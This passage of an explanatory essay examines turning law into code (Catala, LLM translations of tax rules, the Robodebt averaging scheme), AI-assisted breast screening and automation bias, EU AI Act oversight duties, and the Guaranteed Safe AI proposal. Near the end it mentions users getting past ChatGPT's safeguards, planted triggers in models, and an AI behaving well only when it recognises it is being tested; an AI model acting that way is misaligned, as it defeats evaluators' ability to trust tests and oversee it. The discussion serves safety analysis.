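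Lawyers and computer scientists have since translated French rules on housing benefits, inheritance and income tax into code (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, 2025). The work on housing benefits involved "micro-choices", small decisions about what the law means. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), these were found through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing outputs. *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a test generator for Catala programs, warns that any translation of law into code is a legal interpretation and can be wrong.

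### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is unclear. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this uncertainty at the edges of general words *open texture*. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, and until the question of an electric toy car comes up, they have not decided whether they care more about quiet or about children's fun. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose, and asked whether the rule would stop veterans from mounting a working army truck in the park as a memorial.

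To code a rule banning vehicles from a park, a programmer could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. The definition is precise, but the rule would then keep out electric wheelchairs and let in a horse and cart.

Benefit law has many such words. Australia pays less to a couple than to two single people, so officials must decide who is living together as a couple. The Social Security Act requires them to consider the pair's finances, household, social life, sexual relationship and commitment to each other, but does not set a weight for each. A published points formula would misclassify some people, because two friends may share a lease and a bank account and a married couple may share neither. Other people would arrange their affairs to get the score they wanted. "Reasonable" is harder still to put into a formula, because an official deciding whether someone had a reasonable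 excuse for missing an appointment may hear one that nobody has listed.

The usual reply, which is fair, is that much of tax and benefit law needs no such judgement. Merigoux and colleagues limit their claims to *computational law*, such as taxes, family benefits and pensions, where the terms are well defined and the rest is arithmetic and dates. But questions of calculation and judgement often occur in the same sentence. In section 121, counting 730 days is arithmetic, but deciding which of two homes was somebody's "principal residence" may require judgement. The Catala program takes the periods of residence as an input, so a person has already answered that question when the program starts. Lorenzo and colleagues likewise say that legal logic in general works as long as people supply the values for the vague terms.

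### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government billed hundreds of thousands of people using a calculation that the law did not allow. Under the Social Security Act, the benefit depended on a person's income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, took a person's income for a longer period, such as a year, from tax office records and spread it evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had reported, the system sent them a letter asking for an explanation. People who could not explain the difference, for instance with payslips that might be years old, could receive a bill.

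Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (these rates are invented). A café worker earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. In the second half the café has no shifts, so the worker correctly reports zero income and receives $500 in each of the 13 fortnights.

- The tax office records 13 × $1,600 = $20,800 for the year.
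- Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $800 each.
- At $800, the benefit would be $500 − 0.5 × $700 = $150.
- The system concludes that it overpaid $350 in each of 13 fortnights and demands $4,550.

The worker owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. Students were also at risk because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later inquiry.

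The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about $4,070 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), in which Justice Murphy approved a $112 million class action settlement. By then the government had conceded a test case, withdrawn the debts and promised refunds. Some people told the court they had considered suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money he did not owe.

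Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and noted that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme then obtained many thousands of documents, and its *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted its main finding in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

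Two members of the class action used the new documents to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government settled before any court ruled on that claim. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach approved up to $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation, on top of the earlier $112 million. Most eligible people can choose between an individual assessment and a fixed payment of $1,750 or $1,000. The fixed amount depends mainly on whether the government took money they did not owe. Close relatives of people whose deaths Robodebt contributed to can also claim if they suffered psychiatric illness as a result.

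About 125,000 people stand to receive compensation that the government plans to exempt from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements.

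### Whether a proof would have stopped it

Let *b*(*y*) be the benefit due in a fortnight with income *y*. For somebody who claims in *n* fortnights, the Act requires the total

*b*(*y*₁) + *b*(*y*₂) + … + *b*(*yₙ*),

while Robodebt in effect used *n* × *b*(*m*), where *m* is the average income over the whole period. Engineers could have proved that the software computed this second amount correctly for every person in Australia. The proof would have been valid, and it might have made the scheme harder to challenge. The fault was in the specification.

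If they had used the Act as the specification, the proof would have failed, with the café worker as a counterexample. They might not even have reached the proof, because the Act's formula needs a separate income for each fortnight and the tax office had only a total. A Catala program stops when a value it needs is missing. To keep it running, somebody would have had to write a line of code that used an average instead, directly below the paragraph that requires fortnightly income.

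This probably would not have been enough, because the officials had already received the warning in plain English. The 2026 judgment quotes the royal commission's account. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015, ministers were told in a briefing that the change would need legislation. By early March, the proposal prepared for Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years. People who disregarded their own lawyers and a tribunal could also have disregarded a failed proof, or asked for a proof of an easier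 claim.

Publishing the code from the start, alongside the Act's text, might have helped more. Outsiders could then have seen the mismatch in 2015, much as Merigoux and colleagues found the missing rule in OpenFisca. Even a perfect proof would not have provided this benefit if the program had stayed secret.

### Language models as translators

Lorenzo and colleagues estimate that translating each section of tax law into code by hand takes hours, and the French tax code has about 3,500 pages. They asked language models to write the Catala code for single provisions of French law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced code with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, but code with valid syntax can still misstate the law. The study scored the code mainly by its similarity to human-written code. In one sample, a model's version of a housing benefit rule is almost identical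 to the human version, but the rule ends at the end of December 2023 instead of the end of September, so anyone who used that code would apply an outdated rule for three months.

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) checks results instead. In it, models translate US tax forms and their instructions into code, with one small function for each box on the form. One box, for example, holds the cap on deductions for state and local tax. For most taxpayers in 2025, the cap is $40,000 minus 30% of any income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000. At an income of $550,000, the cap is $25,000.

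The researchers ran the code on practice returns and had the models correct the errors. "Self-debugging" has a model revise the program after seeing which tests failed. The researchers' own method has it rewrite only the functions for boxes with wrong values. They then tested the finished programs on new returns written by accountants. The table shows the share of returns with every checked value right.

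| Model | Fills in the return itself, with web search | Code, first attempt | Code after self-debugging | Code after box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Code that a model has tested and corrected does much better than a model that fills in the return itself. Han and colleagues' repair method helps GPT-5.5 a great deal, but simple self-debugging works better for both Claude models. The comparison may not be exact, because the paper describes a test set of 51 returns, while the percentages are consistent with 50 returns in the first column and 40 in the others.

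The perfect score is also not a proof. The program has more than 10,000 lines of Lean, but it uses Lean as a programming language rather than a proof assistant. Han and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a finite set of returns doesn't establish agreement for every taxpayer. They chose forms over statutes partly because forms need much less interpretation, since government lawyers have already done most of it.

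Results on the law itself are weaker, though they come from older models. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that turned US tax law into software and passed 45% of tests in the worst case, against 9% to 15% for single, larger models. Testing was difficult because finding the right answer can itself require interpreting the statute. The agents partly avoided this problem by comparing related cases. For example, if a larger deduction raises a household's tax bill, something is probably wrong, even though nobody may know exactly what the household owes. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o struggled to find an inconsistency in the US tax code unless an expert guided it. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) reports that when AI agents translated the EU's data protection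 law, most failures came from choices about what to represent rather than from faulty logic.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reviews how researchers have checked translations of law into code. They have compared them with the administration's own code, a calculator, other translations, or a single official outcome. The review found no earlier study that graded the rules against independent records of real outcomes across successive versions of a law. An agency's software can misapply the law, so matching its output doesn't show that a translation is correct. In 2016, a check against Robodebt's own output would have marked a translation correct for averaging income.

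### Calculation, facts and appeal

The calculation is best suited to proof. Once lawyers have approved and published one reading of the statute, engineers can prove that the software follows that reading for every possible set of incomes. An AI system can write much of the code and the proof.

Officials still have to establish the facts the calculation needs, such as what the café worker earned in each fortnight or whether two people are a couple. Under the 2021 court declarations, a debt based on averaging is invalid if the government had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. Someone has to judge whether such evidence is good enough. Under Robodebt, a missing payslip was grounds for a bill. When a fact is missing, the software should instead stop until an official finds it.

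People also need a way to dispute the facts and the reading of the law. Catala can print a log that links each step of a calculation to the paragraph of law behind it, and Merigoux and colleagues think this could become an explanation for citizens. Such a log would have shown the café worker an income of $800 in fortnights without any work. But an appeal that corrects one bill leaves the rule in place for everyone else. Murphy wrote that the government should have either followed the tribunal's decisions or challenged them in court. Since all the debts came from the same software, the government could have applied the first of those decisions to everyone by changing the program once.

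## Cancer screening, where people judge what cannot be specified

No record states whether a woman who comes for breast screening has cancer, whereas an official can look up a café worker's income on a payslip. Radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, look for signs of cancer in a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and call women with suspicious images back for further tests. AI software now helps some radiologists read mammograms. Nobody can write a specification for "this image shows cancer", any more than for "this image shows a runway".

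A person can look at a picture of a runway and tell whether the software was right about it, but this check often fails with cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied 119 *interval cancers*, which are cancers found between screenings, from a Swiss programme. When radiologists went back to the screening images, they found nothing abnormal in 82 cases (69%). Some of those tumours may have left no trace on the images. If so, two women could have practically identical mammograms and different diagnoses, and no formula that uses only the image could be right about both.

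### What could still be proved

Much of the software around the image does have a specification. Suppose the AI gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, and the clinic wants a second opinion on every 10. Engineers could prove the following:

For every examination with a score of 10, two different radiologists record an opinion before the woman receives a result.

They could also prove that the program never files one woman's images under another's name, swaps left and right, or loses an examination. Any of these faults could harm a patient as badly as a misread image. The proof would rule them out for every examination, as long as the clinic's staff enter the right name.

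In principle, the tools that check aircraft networks could prove that tiny changes to a mammogram's pixels don't change its score. But software that gave every mammogram a score of 1 would pass that test, and it would be right about more than 99% of the women screened, because fewer than 1% of them have cancer. Even deciding which changes are too small to matter is a medical question, since an early cancer may appear only as a few specks of calcium.

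None of these theorems connects the score to the disease. To establish that connection, somebody has to follow a large number of women and count who falls ill.

### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and later excluded 19. The median age was about 54. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend.

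In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination first. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings in the image for the radiologists, according to Lund University. It made no diagnoses on its own.

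The researchers reported the results in three stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, presents them together. The first stage was a safety check on 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They called back 2.2% of women, against 2.0% without AI, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

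In the full trial, cancer detection was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The workload would have fallen by about half if only one radiologist had read each examination, so the software can't have given many examinations a 10.

Higher detection would be less impressive if the new method also missed dangerous cancers more often. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which took two years of follow-up to measure. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported this rate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

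| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

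The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, here 20%. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial narrowly met its goal. A summary on the news site ecancer reports that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

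The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the next two years. Some of the remaining 1.2 would presumably have turned up at a later screening. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and the women had treatment they didn't need. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for *in situ* ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so both questions are open.

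### What kind of evidence a trial is

Unlike a proof, MASAI gives only averages, with a margin of error, for one country's programme and one AI product. It cannot guarantee any particular woman's result. One or two of every 1,000 women in the AI group had an interval cancer.

In exchange, nobody had to specify cancer in terms of pixels. The researchers only needed to know which women were later diagnosed. They also tested the software, the radiologists and the clinic's routines together, so a weakness in any of them could show up in the count. Waymo's crash statistics share this advantage, but Waymo has to estimate how human drivers would have done, whereas random assignment gave MASAI a comparison group that differed from the AI group only by chance.

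The trial also differs from a radiologist's opinion of a mammogram, or a hospital manager's opinion of the software, because the researchers set the margin and the main outcome in their protocol, and the result could have gone against them. They used judgement in choosing the margin, because the right number could not be calculated. Twenty per cent of 1.76 is about 0.35 per 1,000, so they were prepared to call the new method acceptable if it led to no more than about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

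People also have to judge how far MASAI's result extends. The trial used version 1.7 of the software. In a later comparison on stored mammograms, version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for version 1.7. The new version is probably better, but nobody has repeated MASAI with it. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has begun recruiting for a trial called EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026)). It will cost £10 million and take three years (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)). Clinics may well be using newer software by the time it ends.

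### When the AI is wrong

In MASAI a radiologist always had the last word. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this protects patients less than one might hope.

The best known study is from 2023, by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram they showed a suggested rating, which they falsely said came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

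| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated these images without a suggestion, so the gap combines the help they got from good advice with the harm from bad advice. Their answers had no consequences, and real software is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. With 30% of suggestions wrong, a gap of 60 percentage points lowers the inexperienced group's average score by 18 points, but at 2% it would lower it by only 1.2. A strong automation bias is therefore compatible with a good overall result like MASAI's, although it would still harm the few patients whose images the AI misreads. Radiologists might also become more trusting as errors become rarer.

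AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS readers assessed 60 examinations, with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they could see that the AI had flagged nothing. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

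More recent experiments also found that AI errors mislead beginners, but found little or no effect on more experienced readers. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was wrong, the share of cases in which junior trainees recommended the right next step fell from 77% to 45%. In the cases with cancer, it fell from 92% to 48%. The share for senior trainees hardly changed, from 91% to 89%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which AI had falsely marked bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers correctly called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI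 and 23% with it, while very experienced readers scored 63% both times.

The very experienced radiologists in 2023 did much worse than that. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Atman and colleagues' trainees read a written description of the findings, so a senior trainee could easily see that a low risk estimate didn't fit. Rating a mammogram leaves more room for doubt, which makes a radiologist easier to persuade.

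Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it came from an "AI" or a "human expert". In another trial, 44 doctors reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### Skills without the AI

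Overseers also have to keep their skills, and using AI may make that harder. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted suspicious spots on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas less often in unassisted colonoscopies after they had started using such software. The study compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds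 of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study compared different patients in two periods rather than randomising them, and something else may have changed at the clinics. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients more likely to have adenomas, for instance, the detection rate among the rest would have fallen without any loss of skill. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

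A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
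|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Both results could be right if the effect fades after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since the AI hadn't helped them. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

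Okumura and colleagues in Japan found that doctors' detection without AI held steady over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called "a reassuring signal". But the doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

The evidence for lasting skill loss is still weak. Even a temporary loss would matter for oversight, because doctors are supposed to catch the cases that the AI gets wrong. A hospital that used the AI on every patient might never notice that its doctors had become worse at screening without it, since the AI would make up for their lost skill.

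### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green drew on findings of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and found two flaws in them. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as telling good recommendations from bad ones. The second is that requiring a person to review each decision therefore makes a faulty system look safe, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of on the people who built or bought the system.

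Some faults are invisible to the person using the tool. Hundreds of US hospitals used the sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and could not calculate either figure. Another widely used program was meant to identify patients who needed extra care, but its designers had trained it to predict medical costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the program failed to select many of them. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor checking individual recommendations would have had little chance of discovering this specification gap.

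Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the system went into use.

One answer to Green is that the experiments exaggerate the danger, because their designers planted far more errors than real systems make. In the MASAI trial, which tested radiologists and AI together under normal conditions, the combination did better than two radiologists. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks human oversight never works, but a weaker one to Green, who wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt a system, and few systems have it.

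Others would keep the requirement but measure whether it works. Sánchez notes that someone can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by countersigning recommendations without reading them, and suggests tracking how often clinicians overrule the AI and testing them periodically without it. A low overrule rate is hard to interpret, because radiologists may have stopped thinking for themselves or the software may be very good.

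Another reason to have a human reviewer, besides catching errors, is that patients are owed an explanation from somebody who takes responsibility. But taking responsibility is currently awkward, because a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

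If a human check adds nothing, a clinic could drop it and test the software alone. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, a program that looks for eye disease without specialist review found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it. These results met the targets agreed with the US regulator. MASAI provides no evidence for dropping the human check in breast screening, because a radiologist read every image.

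### What Article 14 demands

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, which include most medical AI. The consolidated text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. It requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to supply them in a way that enables those people to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
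- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button

These measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context in which it is used. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they are meant to address the risks that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

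The Act improves on the policies Green criticised in one respect, because it requires developers to make oversight possible instead of only requiring someone to sign off. But it requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, and the experiments give little reason to think awareness is enough. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of the AI's errors an overseer should catch. Developers also have to anticipate a bias that arises later, in busy clinics they don't run.

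Article 14 is stricter for one type of system, software that identifies people remotely, for example from a camera in a public place. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Breast screening has no such rule, and MASAI reduced the reading workload by using one reader instead of two for most women.

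Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The dates are now:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses on the Act's own list, such as biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
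| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including most medical AI | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe complains that medical devices did not get the exemption that industrial AI received. The association wanted the requirements to come only through existing medical-device law.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private clinic that bought a program in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 ever applying to the program. The same regulation relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support such learning but need not guarantee a particular level.

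### When a human check adds safety

The studies suggest several things an overseer needs, of which *feedback* is perhaps the best supported. After their centres introduced AI, the 19 Polish doctors did about 34 unassisted colonoscopies each. At the old rate a doctor would have found adenomas in nine or ten of those patients, and at the new rate in seven or eight. Nobody would notice that difference from memory. The possible problem emerged only from a count across four centres, just as the sepsis tool's poor performance emerged only from a study of 38,455 hospital stays. In screening, a radiologist who misses a cancer may not hear of it for two years, if at all, unless the programme traces interval cancers and reports them back.

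Readers' independence from the AI can matter as much as their skill. Suppose that an AI system misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If readers caught 71% of those, as the NHS readers did when they worked alone, about 3 would still be missed. If they caught 39%, as they did when they could see that the AI had marked nothing, about 6 would be. One way to protect independence is to hide the AI's result until the radiologists have given their opinions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study of this approach, called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each image, and a high AI score could send the case to a group discussion even if neither of them had been worried. This worked better than conventional reading. However, it doesn't save the labour that MASAI saved, and MASAI got good results with the AI's marks visible. No trial described here compares the two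 arrangements directly.

The evidence on *time* is mostly indirect. Attention declines with fatigue and heavy caseloads, and an overseer who has only a few seconds for each case can do little except agree with the AI. In the MASAI trial, AI cut the reading workload by 44%. A screening programme could use the time saved to read difficult images more slowly, or employ fewer radiologists and leave each as hurried as before. The trial does not show whether the second choice would be as safe.

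*Authority to overrule* helps only if the overseer can tell when to use it. In a trial of 50 doctors working through difficult written cases, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors could reject its advice and may have rejected much that was right, although the trial didn't establish why they gained so little. A mark on a mammogram is easier to check than a whole diagnosis, because the radiologist can look at the marked spot, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same work as making one.

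Authority over single cases is also not enough to correct faults that show up only in statistics. A nurse who distrusts a sepsis alert can ignore it for one patient, but the tool will keep missing cases until someone who has seen the hospital-wide figures is allowed to switch it off.

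## Guaranteed Safe AI and the UK programme built on it

*Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a mathematical proof where a person would otherwise approve each decision. A human reviewer may simply go along with the AI system, as a radiologist might when checking its advice one image at a time. Under the proposal, the system may suggest any action, but the action takes effect only after a separate program, the *gatekeeper*, has checked a proof that it is acceptable. People define "acceptable" in writing beforehand.

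The name Guaranteed Safe AI comes from the paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The 17 researchers who wrote it include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known figures in AI, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on the Reluplex study of aircraft networks.

### How the three parts fit together

The proposal has three parts: a world model, a specification and a *verifier*, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model. Suppose an AI system runs the cooling in a vaccine store, and the specification requires the temperature to stay below 8 °C. The store is at 5 °C, and the AI proposes switching off the compressor for 20 minutes to save electricity. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 0.1 °C a minute while the compressor is off. The verifier can prove that the store will reach at most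 7 °C, so the gatekeeper allows the action. If the AI proposes 40 minutes, the store could reach 9 °C according to the model, so the gatekeeper blocks the action, even though the store would stay below 8 °C on most days.

This world model gives only an upper limit on the temperature, not a prediction of it. Engineers call such a model a *sound over-approximation*, because it allows for everything that can happen and probably for some things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. Nobody can predict exactly what a warehouse worker will do, but the model can include a range of behaviour, such as leaving the door open for up to ten minutes. The proof must then hold for the whole range.

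The verifier needs to examine only what the AI system produces, such as a plan, a program or a small controller, so the proof does not depend on how the system works inside. This is a large part of the proposal's appeal, because the tools that verify aircraft neural networks cannot handle large language models.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a selection of the grades.

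| Part | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics; 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
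| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a panel of human judges; 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests; 2: a standard set of tests | 4: automated search for failures; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: a known limit on what the search has missed; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

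"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or above. Grade 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people can rely on a small proof checker instead of reading the proof.

Human judges rank near the bottom of the specification scale. But a grade doesn't indicate how likely an approach is to work, and nobody knows how to write a specification of grade 7. A high grade for one part also can't make up for a low grade in another. For example, a perfect proof about a simulator that nobody can inspect shows only what will happen in the simulator.

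The paper's examples vary considerably in how close they are to a formal statement. For an AI that translates programs between programming languages, the specification is that the old and new programs do the same thing, which engineers know how to express formally. For a medical AI, the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases based on the presenting symptoms". This restates the goal, and the breast-screening studies suggest why a formula would be hard to find.

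### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues would keep testing AI systems, but they argue that when testers search for dangerous behaviour and find none, nobody can tell how much they missed. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. In the worst case, a model may contain a deliberately planted trigger that no practical test would find.

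Testing also relies on conditions in use resembling those in the test. A self-driving car may have a good record until other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. More troublingly, an AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, which further tests of the same kind would not reveal. Opponents may also be better at finding weaknesses than the testers were.

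The paper uses bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% a decade. The example supports using theory as well as trial and error, but it is weaker evidence for formal proof, since engineers made bridges safer with calculations and safety margins.

A guarantee based on a world model has its own weak point, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge with a formula. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most *ε*, given that it has been right so far. If a proof shows that the system meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, then it does so in reality with probability at least

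(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

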